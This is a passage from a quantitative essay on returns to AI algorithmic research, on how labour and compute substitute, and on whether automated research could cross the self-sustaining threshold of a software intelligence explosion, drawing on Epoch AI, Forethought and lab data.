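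$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = 0.6 \times 1.2 - 0.43 \times 1.12 \approx 0.24$$

That is an increase in $g_A$ of about 2% in the first month. As progress speeds up, it also uses up the easier ideas more quickly, so the acceleration weakens. It ends when $g_A$ reaches 1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68. The full path is

$$g_A(t) = \frac{g^*}{1 + \left(\dfrac{g^*}{g_0} - 1\right)e^{-\lambda g_R t}}$$

where $g_0$ is the old rate, $g^*$ is the new settled rate and $t$ is the number of years since the break.

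| Years after the break | $g_A$ | Algorithmic progress | $g_A/g_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 3.1× a year | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 3.9× | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4.5× | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 4.9× | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 5.2× | 1.38 |
| Eventually | 1.68 | 5.4× | 1.40 |

The true value of $r$ is 1.4 throughout, but an analyst who divided one growth rate by the other just after the break would get 0.93 and might conclude that returns to research had fallen by a third.

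The acceleration would also be hard to detect. Progress would average 3.8× a year over the first two years, leaving efficiency only about 1.5 times as high as it would have been without the break. An error of that size in estimates of training compute could hide the whole effect.

How quickly progress adjusts depends on $\lambda$ as well as $r$. With $r$ still at 1.4, the pace after two years would be 3.9× a year if $\lambda$ were 0.3, and 5.0× if it were 1. A break in inputs could therefore make it possible to estimate $\lambda$, unlike a period of settled growth, but this would require much better measurements of progress than anyone has published. The value of 0.6 comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Houlden (2025), who say they know of no good evidence for it. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) cite a meta-analysis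 that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research inputs. This supports a value below 1, but the meta-analysis wasn't about AI.

The model also assumes that research improves algorithms immediately. In practice, a lab has to test an idea, include it in a large training run and release the resulting model. If this takes a year, a break at the start of 2023 would not raise the rate among newly released models to 4.5× until the start of 2026.

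If research effort instead doubled overnight and then went back to growing at 0.8, progress would jump from 3.1× a year to 5.5× and fall to 3.6× within two years. The 2023 surge in chip sales looked more like such a jump than a lasting change in growth. It could have caused a burst of algorithmic progress that has since faded, even if faster hiring continues to have a gradual effect.

### Four combinations of inputs and progress

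The table shows how to interpret the data depending on whether growth in measured inputs has broken upwards and whether algorithmic progress has accelerated.

| Inputs and progress | What it implies for $r$ | Possible lags | Possible unmeasured inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs break upwards, progress accelerates | $r$ may be unchanged. The ratio $g_A/g_R$ is too low until growth settles | Progress should rise gradually over several years | None needed if the acceleration is about the size the model predicts |
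| Inputs break upwards, progress doesn't accelerate | $r$ may have fallen, but a few years of data can't show it | The extra effort may not have had time to take effect | Headcount may overstate research labour, for example if most new staff work in sales |
| Inputs don't break, progress accelerates | $r$ may have risen, perhaps because researchers opened up a new area with easy gains | An earlier break in inputs may still be taking effect | AI labour, spending on data or better researchers may be missing from the figures |
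| Inputs don't break, progress doesn't accelerate | $g_A/g_R$ is a reasonable estimate of $r$ | Growth has probably settled | A missing input that grows steadily can still bias $r$ |

To check whether an acceleration matches the inputs, an analyst can rearrange the adjustment equation to find how fast research effort must have grown:

$$g_R = \frac{g_A}{r} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt}$$

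Suppose algorithmic progress rose from 3× to 10× a year over two years. With $r$ at 1.4 and $\lambda$ at 0.6, research effort must have grown by an average of about 5.9× a year over that period. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew 2–3× a year, and the available estimates of research compute growth are also far below 5.9×. An acceleration this large would therefore put the data in the third row of the table even if measured inputs had also broken upwards, because the break in inputs would be too small to explain the acceleration.

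A higher $r$ would reduce the gap. If $r$ were 2.4, research effort would need to grow about 3.7× a year, which is close to the top of the range for staff. There may also have been no such acceleration, since the 10× figure includes post-training and the 3× figure does not.

The second case, in which inputs grow faster but progress doesn't speed up, is even harder to establish. In the illustration above, the inputs eventually raise progress from 3.1× to 5.4× a year. A test on sixteen models spread over three years would reliably detect only a much larger change, from 3× to about 9×. Failing to find an acceleration is therefore weak evidence about whether $r$ has fallen.

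### Why an acceleration driven by hiring would fade

If faster growth in researchers and chips accounts for a rise in $g_A$, the same research process is receiving more inputs, so the rise is not evidence that AI systems are speeding up their own development. The faster progress lasts only while those inputs keep growing at the higher rate.

If progress in the illustration has settled at 5.4× a year and growth in research effort then falls from 1.2 back to 0.8, progress slows to 3.6× a year after two years and keeps slowing towards 3.1×. If research effort instead stops growing, progress slows to 2.0× a year after two years and 1.4× after five, even though the laboratory still has all its researchers and computers.

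The ratio $g_A/g_R$ is also misleading when growth in research effort slows, but in the other direction. Just after that growth falls to 0.8, the ratio is 1.68/0.8 = 2.1, well above the true $r$ of 1.4. An analyst could mistake a hiring slowdown for a sharp improvement in returns to research.

A match between inputs and progress rules out feedback only if the inputs exclude AI labour. If AI labour caused the rise in $g_R$, total inputs would still match the acceleration, but better algorithms would have produced part of those inputs. Testing for feedback therefore needs separate figures for human labour, experimental compute and AI labour. Even if those figures show feedback, it could speed up progress for a time without being strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

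### Published estimates of $r$

Most estimates of $r$ for algorithms come from fields other than large language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects several, including those from *Estimating Idea Production*.

| Source | Field and period | Measure of research input | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Number of researchers | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
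| The same | Computer chess | – | 0.8 |
| The same | Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | – | 1.6 |
| The same | Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | – | 3.5 |
| The same | Linear programming | – | 1.1 |
| Forethought | Algorithms in general, inputs from 1970 to 2014 | US programming jobs and computer science degrees | about 4 |
| Forethought, overall judgement | AI software | – | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with hardware fixed |
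| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, with AI doing all the research and compute fixed | – | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Progress in language models from 2012 to 2023, inputs mostly from 2022 to 2025 | Staff and compute | 1.0 |

The computer vision figure is the most relevant of the direct estimates. Its range covers the 5th to 95th percentiles, but Forethought notes that the true uncertainty is wider because the number of researchers may not be the right measure of research input. Training efficiency in computer vision doubled about every nine months, a log rate of 0.92 a year. If growth was steady, an $r$ of 1.4 would imply that research input grew at a log rate of 0.66 a year, nearly doubling annually. The broader population of US AI researchers grew by only about 10% a year between the five-year periods starting in 2005 and 2015, which would put $r$ close to 10. That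 is almost certainly too high, since computer vision probably attracted people faster than AI as a whole after 2012, but it shows that the choice of input series can matter more than the statistical uncertainty.

Forethought's estimate of returns to research for algorithms in general is rougher. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, US programming employment rose about 12-fold and the number of computer science graduates 20- to 25-fold, which Forethought converts to input growth of around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an estimate of 4. Many of these programmers and graduates never worked on improving algorithms, and Forethought warns against taking the result very seriously.

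Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision figure and adjust it in five steps:

1. They double it to 2.8, because a more efficient training method can also produce a more capable model.
2. They raise it to 4 to include post-training.
3. They lower it to 3, because experimental compute doesn't grow in their scenario.
4. They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only at new, larger scales.
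5. They lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably get worse before AI can fully automate research.

The adjustments first nearly triple the estimate and then cut it by 70%, so a final result close to 1.4 does not confirm the original figure. Davidson and Houlden don't put much faith in the specific numbers either, and describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Their $r$ also has a narrower meaning than $\lambda/\beta$. It measures the return when AI labour grows but experimental compute stays fixed, so they multiply $\lambda/\beta$ by labour's share of the contribution to research, which they put at 0.5. With their central values of $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$, this gives their headline figure of 1.2. If all inputs grew together, the return would be 0.6/0.25 = 2.4. They also measure efficiency differently, counting any improvement as a doubling if it is as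 useful as having twice as many AI researchers working in parallel. Their 1.2 is therefore not directly comparable with the 1.0 from Cunningham and colleagues.

### Replacing 3× with 10× a year

Cunningham and colleagues get $r = 1$ by assuming that both efficiency and research effort triple every year:

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho argues that estimates of $r$ based on 3× a year are too low, because he now thinks algorithmic progress is closer to 10×. He expects the correction to raise them "several-fold". With input growth unchanged, it roughly doubles them:

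$$r = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1$$

His 80% interval for progress, 2× to 50× a year, gives values of $r$ from 0.6 to 3.6.

This correction is right only if the growth rates of progress and inputs cover the same period. If progress has sped up in recent years, combining the recent 10× with slower input growth from before 2023 would overstate the returns to research, because it would leave out the larger research effort behind some of the gains.

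A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.35× a year before 2023 (a log rate of 0.30), and the computing power of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5× a year since 2019 (a log rate of 0.92). Weighting labour at one third and compute at two thirds gives older input growth of 0.71. This is only an illustration, because the figures cover a single company and the largest machines. For recent input growth, the table uses $\ln 3$, or 1.10, from Cunningham and colleagues.

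| Algorithmic progress | Older inputs ($g_R = 0.71$) | Recent inputs ($g_R = 1.10$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, models up to 2023 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10× a year, recent models | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Estimates of the returns to research, $r$, are 1.5 for the older data and 2.1 for the recent data when progress and inputs are measured over the same period. Mismatched periods give values from 1.0 to 3.2. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate $r$ with mismatched periods, because their progress estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023 while most of their input data are newer. They justify the combination partly by noting that the progress estimate dates from 2024, but that is only its publication date. If inputs grew more slowly before 2023, their $r$ of 1 is too low.

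The rise from 1.5 to 2.1 doesn't show that returns to research have improved. If the older 3× estimate had covered post-training, as the recent 10× does, the older $r$ would have been higher. The upward break in inputs may also be too recent for growth to have settled, in which case the recent ratio understates $r$. These problems bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody has good enough data to correct for both.

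### The threshold at $r = 1$

Many forecasts treat $r = 1$ as the point above which AI research could accelerate without any outside help. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Replacing $R$ with $A$ in the Jones model gives

$$g_A = c\,A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, so that $r$ is above 1, progress speeds up as efficiency rises. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows down, and if $r$ is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate.

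Forethought explains the threshold with an example in which one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same hardware can then run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last (equivalent to an $r$ of 0.63), the second doubling needs six papers and takes three months, and the third takes 4.5 months. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as much research as the last (an $r$ of 1.7), the second needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Efficiency would then become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would slow real progress before that point.

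The threshold depends on several assumptions:

- AI systems can do every part of the research, so people don't hold it up.
- Doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research effort. Training efficiency may not have this effect, and Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in it lets a developer run only two to four times as many copies of a model.
- Fixed experimental compute doesn't reduce the return to extra AI labour. If it does, $\lambda/\beta$ has to be well above 1. With their labour share of 0.5, it has to be above 2.
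- $r$ doesn't fall as algorithms approach their limits.

Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption that efficiency and research effort rise together with two quantities that could in principle be measured. In their version, acceleration is self-sustaining if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the effect of capability on research effort. They estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5, using the ECI as the measure of capability. With $r$ at 1, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Their rough estimate from engineers' own reports is 9%, which they consider very likely too high, so they conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining.

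This conclusion depends on their value of $r$. The requirement falls to 11% if $r$ is 1.4, and to about 7% if it is 2.1. Accepting both Ho's 10× a year and the engineers' reports would put AI past the threshold. If $r$ is above about 1.7, the calculation alone doesn't support their conclusion, which then depends on doubts about the 9% figure.

Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily mean explosive growth. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software changes the time needed for the next one by a factor of

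$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)}$$

where $p$, about 0.3, is the effect of extra parallel AI labour on the pace of research. If $r$ stayed at their central value of 1.2, software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before progress became twice as fast. They expect $r$ to fall along the way, so progress would start slowing before that. Most of the dramatic speed-up in their forecasts comes from the sudden arrival of a large AI workforce, which makes software progress about eight times faster at the outset in their central case. They think there is a roughly 60% chance that progress would then accelerate further.

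### Gains from larger training runs

Ho's main objection to all these estimates is that the gains they attribute to researchers may have come from using scale-dependent algorithms in larger training runs, which would make $r$ too high.

The effect could be large enough to reverse a conclusion about the threshold. Suppose efficiency grows 3× a year, but new ideas account for only 1.71× and larger training runs for the rest, as in the earlier illustration of scale-dependent progress. If research effort grows at a log rate of 0.8, the usual calculation gives

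$$r = \frac{1.10}{0.8} \approx 1.4$$

Counting only new ideas gives

$$r = \frac{0.54}{0.8} \approx 0.7$$

In this example, AI systems that took over all the research would speed up progress if training compute kept growing, but the feedback would fade if compute stopped growing.

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho knows of no model that explicitly treats growth in training compute as a source of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden do allow for it when they lower $r$ from 3 to 1.7. They base the reduction on two estimates for image recognition. Efficiency doubles every 9 months in one and every 16 months in the other, which is measured at a fixed level of ability. But they acknowledge that this isn't a proper test of fixed hardware, because the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls over time.

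Future progress may also depend less on scale than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Better data might also help, since its benefits may depend less on scale. Ho accepts that such workarounds are possible but suspects they are hard to find, because researchers would otherwise have found more of them already.

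## Whether labour or compute limits progress

Weighting labour and compute by their shares of spending gives a fair measure of research effort while both grow at their usual pace. A large change in either one can shift the weights. Researchers with too few chips wait for experiments to finish, and a laboratory with too few researchers can't make good use of its chips. A surge in hiring after ChatGPT's release could therefore have affected algorithmic progress very differently from an equally large surge in computing power.

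### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$R = \left(\kappa E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\kappa) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $R$ is research effort, $E$ is experimental compute, $L$ is research labour and $\kappa$ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily a laboratory can replace one input with the other. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and increasing only one eventually stops helping. If $\sigma$ is above 1, they are substitutes. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $E^{\kappa}L^{1-\kappa}$, and a 1% increase in a given input always raises $R$ by the same percentage.

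The table illustrates how much research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming equal weights and equal starting amounts for the two.

| $\sigma$ | Labour doubles | Labour grows 10× | Labour grows 1,000× | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08× | 1.08× | 1.08× | 1.08× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 32× | none |
| 2 | 1.46× | 4.3× | 266× | none |

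A $\sigma$ of 0.5 and a $\sigma$ of 2 give similar results when labour doubles once, but very different results when it grows a thousandfold, as it might if AI systems took over research. The value of $\sigma$ therefore matters much more for forecasting automated research than for explaining the hiring of 2023.

Whitfill and Wu derive what such a takeover would require if compute stayed fixed. With $\sigma$ above 1, progress could keep accelerating as long as returns to research, $r$, exceed 1. With $\sigma$ below 1, it could only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. A constant human staff could then also produce an explosion. They consider that fairly implausible.

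If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $r$ has to be multiplied by labour's share of research input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share at about two thirds, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, adjusted for non-research staff and pay in shares. That leaves labour with about a third, which cuts all the paper's estimates of $r$ to a third and brings every central estimate below 1.

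### Conflicting estimates from four laboratories

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies respond to prices. If a company minimises its costs, then

$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of compute. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a $\sigma$ of 2 uses four times as much compute per researcher. A company with a $\sigma$ of 0 changes nothing.

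One study uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The study estimates an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour ($\sigma$) of 2.58, which indicates that the two are strong substitutes.

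Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The relevant input is then research compute divided by training compute, so each experiment gets more expensive as frontier models grow. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, but companies did little to replace experiments with people. The estimated $\sigma$ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

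| Data (standard error in brackets) | $\sigma$, raw compute | $\sigma$, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

For raw compute, a different calculation of compute prices lowers the estimate from 2.58 to just below 1, at 0.89, so Whitfill and Wu's description of these results as qualitatively similar isn't quite right. The estimate from 2020 onwards, the period most relevant to a break after ChatGPT, is also statistically compatible with 1.

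The near-frontier estimates look more consistent, but they have a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu fixed research compute at a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. The estimates therefore depend entirely on how headcount varied with prices and training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the results could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed.

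The prices are uncertain too. Financial statements give reliable figures for average pay at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary is always 40% of total pay. If shares and bonuses grew faster than salaries in the competition for researchers after 2022, the wage series rises too slowly and the raw-compute estimate of $\sigma$ is probably too high. For compute, they used rental prices and had to guess which chips each company was using.

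Critics have also questioned whether companies respond to these prices as the formula requires. Large buyers get discounts on chips, and rapid hiring has costs that don't appear in wages. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its compute would raise it only 1.18-fold. A company minimising its costs would then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute, but the critic thought Anthropic spent only about 0.28 times as much. If those guesses are even roughly right, spending doesn't reliably show how much each input contributes.

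Another critic calculated that the OpenAI research compute recorded in the dataset for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company spent around $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Undercounting would bias the estimate of $\sigma$ if it varied with prices, but not if it were by a constant factor.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The two versions give opposite answers, and neither the data nor economic theory shows which is right. If the raw-compute version were correctly specified, adding training compute to it shouldn't have changed the estimate. The large change is therefore a reason to distrust 2.58, though it doesn't support −0.10 either, because of how the experiment counts were constructed.

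### Forecasting progress from compute alone

Whitfill and colleagues avoid estimating $\sigma$ by assuming that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic research. In settled growth, algorithmic progress is then

$$g_A = r\,g_E$$

where $g_E$ is the growth rate of experimental compute. METR's time horizon grows at the rate

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_F + g_A) = \gamma\,(g_F + r\,g_E)$$

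where $\gamma$ again measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. If experimental and training compute both grow at a rate $g_C$,

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g_C$$

The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.454 and $r$ is 0.95, compute growth of 3.8× a year makes the horizon double every seven months. Halving the log growth rate of compute, to 1.95× a year, lengthens the doubling time to fourteen months.

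The proportionality requires $\gamma$ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the Llama and Qwen models they had used to estimate $\gamma$. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, flattening slightly at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that spending then continues to grow at the 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On these assumptions, compute growth would stay close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slow. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as simple extrapolation suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

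Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. In a simplified case where compute growth halves three years from now, a milestone that was four years away on the old trend is now five years away, and one that was six years away is now nine. If the slowdown comes a year later, every milestone after it is delayed by one year less. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to changes in OpenAI's plans since September 2025. Whitfill and colleagues published a web tool that recalculates it for any compute path.

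The forecast also assumes that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, but METR's trends since 2024 are about twice as fast in log terms as its trends since 2019. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have had to rise from about 4× a year to well over 10×. OpenAI's total computing power grew only around 4× in both 2024 and 2025. METR's trend since 2024 covers a short period and may exaggerate the acceleration, but if even half of it is real, compute growth alone doesn't explain it. Reasoning models are an obvious possible explanation for the rest.

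Adding labour changes the forecast only slightly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues combine labour and compute, assuming $\sigma = 1$ and staff growth of 1.6× a year. In this model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without labour. They give labour a weight of 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill, but Ho and Whitfill's 0.67 is the weight on compute. Swapping the weights makes the cut about 47%.

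Labour has such a small effect on the horizon here partly because training compute raises the horizon directly, whoever does the research. A compute slowdown would therefore slow capability growth even if researchers could completely replace experimental compute. Labour's small effect on the horizon is much weaker evidence about its effect on algorithmic progress.

### Whether researchers can make experiments cheaper

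In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought disputes that compute is such a hard limit. He argues that more or better researchers could get more from the same chips by testing ideas in smaller runs and extrapolating, designing each experiment to answer more questions, or stopping failing runs early. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can train twice as many.

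This last point also affects the estimates of $\sigma$, because if algorithmic progress makes experiments cheaper, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than rental prices. Allowing for this lowers the raw-compute estimate from 2.58 towards 1, though not below it. If algorithmic efficiency has risen as fast as the ratio of wages to rental prices, the corrected value is about 1.8.

Davidson also argues that values of $\sigma$ from the wider economy have implausible consequences for AI. If $\sigma$ were about 0.7, as one estimate for US manufacturing has it, then with equal weights unlimited labour could speed up AI research only about sixfold, however intelligent the extra researchers were. He finds a limit below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold doubtful, which puts $\sigma$ between about 0.83 and 1. Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers,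 not of making them better. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

He concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an acceleration in its early stages, because a $\sigma$ of 0.83 gives much the same results as a $\sigma$ of 1 until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That threshold seems too high. A tenfold increase in labour raises research effort 2.8-fold at 0.83 and 3.2-fold at 1, but a thousandfold increase raises it about 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1.

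The main reply is that an idea that works in a tiny model may fail in a large one, so laboratories need experiments that use, say, 1% as much compute as a frontier training run. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments a laboratory can run if it uses the compute they save to train ever larger models.

Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. A commenter on his essay replies that individual laboratories may have kept the number steady by increasing their research budgets in line with their training runs. Davidson himself isn't confident about the trend.

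Another commenter raised a stronger objection to a low $\sigma$. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers grew by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper. But their compute spending has risen sharply. Davidson accepts this as good evidence against strong complementarity between labour and raw compute. He thinks it is weaker evidence against strong complementarity between labour and the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed much less.

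### Predictions when labour and compute diverge

The next table compares these views in three invented scenarios. In the baseline, research labour doubles each year and experimental compute triples. In the second scenario, a hiring surge raises labour growth to 4× a year, and in the third, compute growth slows to 1.5× a year. The entries are the yearly growth in research effort after many years at those rates.

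| View | Baseline | Hiring surges | Compute slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only compute matters | 3× | 3× | 1.5× |
| $\sigma$ below 1 | 2× | 3× | 1.5× |
| $\sigma$ of 1, compute weighted two thirds | 2.6× | 3.3× | 1.7× |
| $\sigma$ above 1 | 3× | 4× | 2× |

Research effort eventually grows only as fast as the slower-growing input if labour and compute are complements, and as fast as the faster-growing one if they are substitutes. A low elasticity of substitution between them ($\sigma$) therefore doesn't by itself make compute the bottleneck. In the baseline, labour grows more slowly than compute, so faster hiring helps a great deal.

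The near-frontier view gives different predictions because the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant when experimental and training compute grow at the same rate. With $\sigma$ close to zero, research effort would soon stop growing, even during a hiring surge. A slowdown that affected both kinds of compute equally wouldn't change this. If ideas were getting harder to find, algorithmic progress would already be slowing in the baseline. No such slowdown has been visible over the past decade, which is evidence against the extreme version of this view.

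A break in hiring or compute would reveal very little about $\sigma$ within a few years. With labour weighted one third at the start, research effort grows about 3.3× in the first year of the hiring surge whether $\sigma$ is 0.5, 1 or 2. After three years, effort is 2.2, 2.0 or 1.9 times as high as in the baseline, respectively. An early test could, however, reveal whether extra labour has any effect at all.

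### Episodes since 2022

Hiring and sales of AI computing power both surged in 2023, so a later rise in algorithmic progress could have come from either. If compute growth had held steady, the hiring surge would have been a natural test of whether labour limits progress.

From 2024, chip sales grew more slowly, while the leading laboratories kept hiring quickly. If only compute mattered, algorithmic progress should have slowed once the effects of the 2023 surge in chip sales had passed. Instead, capability scores rose faster, although training compute doesn't seem to have grown faster. This is mild evidence against the compute-only view, but reasoning models arrived in the middle of the period, and chips bought during the surge were still producing results.

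OpenAI's move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 might test the near-frontier view. Training compute probably fell while the company's research budget rose, so OpenAI could run many more experiments close to the size of its latest model. If the near-frontier view is right, OpenAI's algorithms should have improved unusually fast in 2025. They may have done, but OpenAI was also expanding reinforcement learning that year, so the cause of any speed-up is unclear.

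US restrictions on chip exports to China, in force since October 2022, have limited compute much more directly than labour. Comparing Chinese and American laboratories with similar staff growth could show how much researchers can make up for scarce chips. The comparison would have to allow for stockpiled chips and for what Chinese developers learn from American models and published research. Otherwise, progress made by catching up would look like researchers making up for the shortage.

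### Proposed experiments

Because these episodes are so hard to interpret, Ho and Whitfill want researchers to run experiments. They propose giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the algorithms. Randomising the budgets matters because better teams often get more chips, which would otherwise skew the comparison. They also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, near-frontier experiments matter less and researchers can save compute by working at small scale. Finally, they want experiments that distinguish gains due to better data from gains due to better algorithms.

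Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour instead of human labour. That would make large changes in labour affordable, although the result might not apply to human researchers.

The cheapest way to estimate $\sigma$ is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In principle, their answers are enough. The answer for doubling both inputs measures the "stepping on toes" effect. Trammell (2026) thinks this effect could hold back progress even when AI systems do the research (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). The other two answers then determine $\sigma$ and the weight on compute.

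In practice, managers would have to give extremely precise answers to distinguish between values of $\sigma$. If doubling both inputs speeds up progress by 52% and the weights are equal, doubling labour alone speeds it up by 19% with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and by 25% with a $\sigma$ of 2. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would work better, because the speed-ups would then be 43% and 141%, respectively. But few managers have seen their staff grow tenfold while their compute stayed the same.

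Universities can run experiments with small models, but these can't establish whether a new algorithm works at the frontier. Ho and Whitfill note that finding out would take a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

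## Whether AI systems' own research work shows in the data

Headcount measures research labour well only while people do all the research. At the leading laboratories, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) now write code and run experiments. Research labour is then closer to

$$L = H \times s \times q + L_{\text{AI}}$$

where the first term is human labour, as before, and $L_{\text{AI}}$ is the agents' work, converted into the hours researchers would have needed for it. Suppose a laboratory keeps 400 researchers for a year, while its agents go from contributing nothing to doing the work of 200 more. Research labour has risen by 50% with no change in headcount.

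Agents may also affect whom laboratories hire. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%. If new staff are more experienced on average, headcount growth understates the growth in human research labour too.

Agents' hours are hard to convert into researchers' hours. At Anthropic, agents' total working hours passed people's in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct personally were working six times as many hours as those employees. But agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the sixfold figure includes this waiting, agents were active for only about 1.2 hours for each hour the employees worked.

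### Agents came too late for a break in 2023 or 2024

Anthropic released a research preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Until then, Claude had written only a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Lines merged per engineer were also flat from 2021 to 2024. Engineers copied snippets from chatbots during that period, but their output should have risen if this had made them much faster.

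OpenAI's agents became important even later. Their total running time across the research organisation was below total human working time until June 2026, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026).

The best-fitting break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is in April 2024, too early for AI systems' own research work to have caused it. That work could explain only an acceleration from 2025 onwards. Epoch AI points to reasoning models as a cause of the 2024 break, and more researchers, more chips and better data may also have contributed.

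### From a faster task to faster progress

Laboratories publish figures on how much work AI does and how much it speeds up particular tasks. Neither measures the speed-up in AI progress, which can be far smaller.

Suppose a research project takes 20 working days, and agents then make the coding ten times faster:

| Stage | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 8 | 0.8 |
| Waiting for training runs | 6 | 6 |
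| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewing code | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12.8 |

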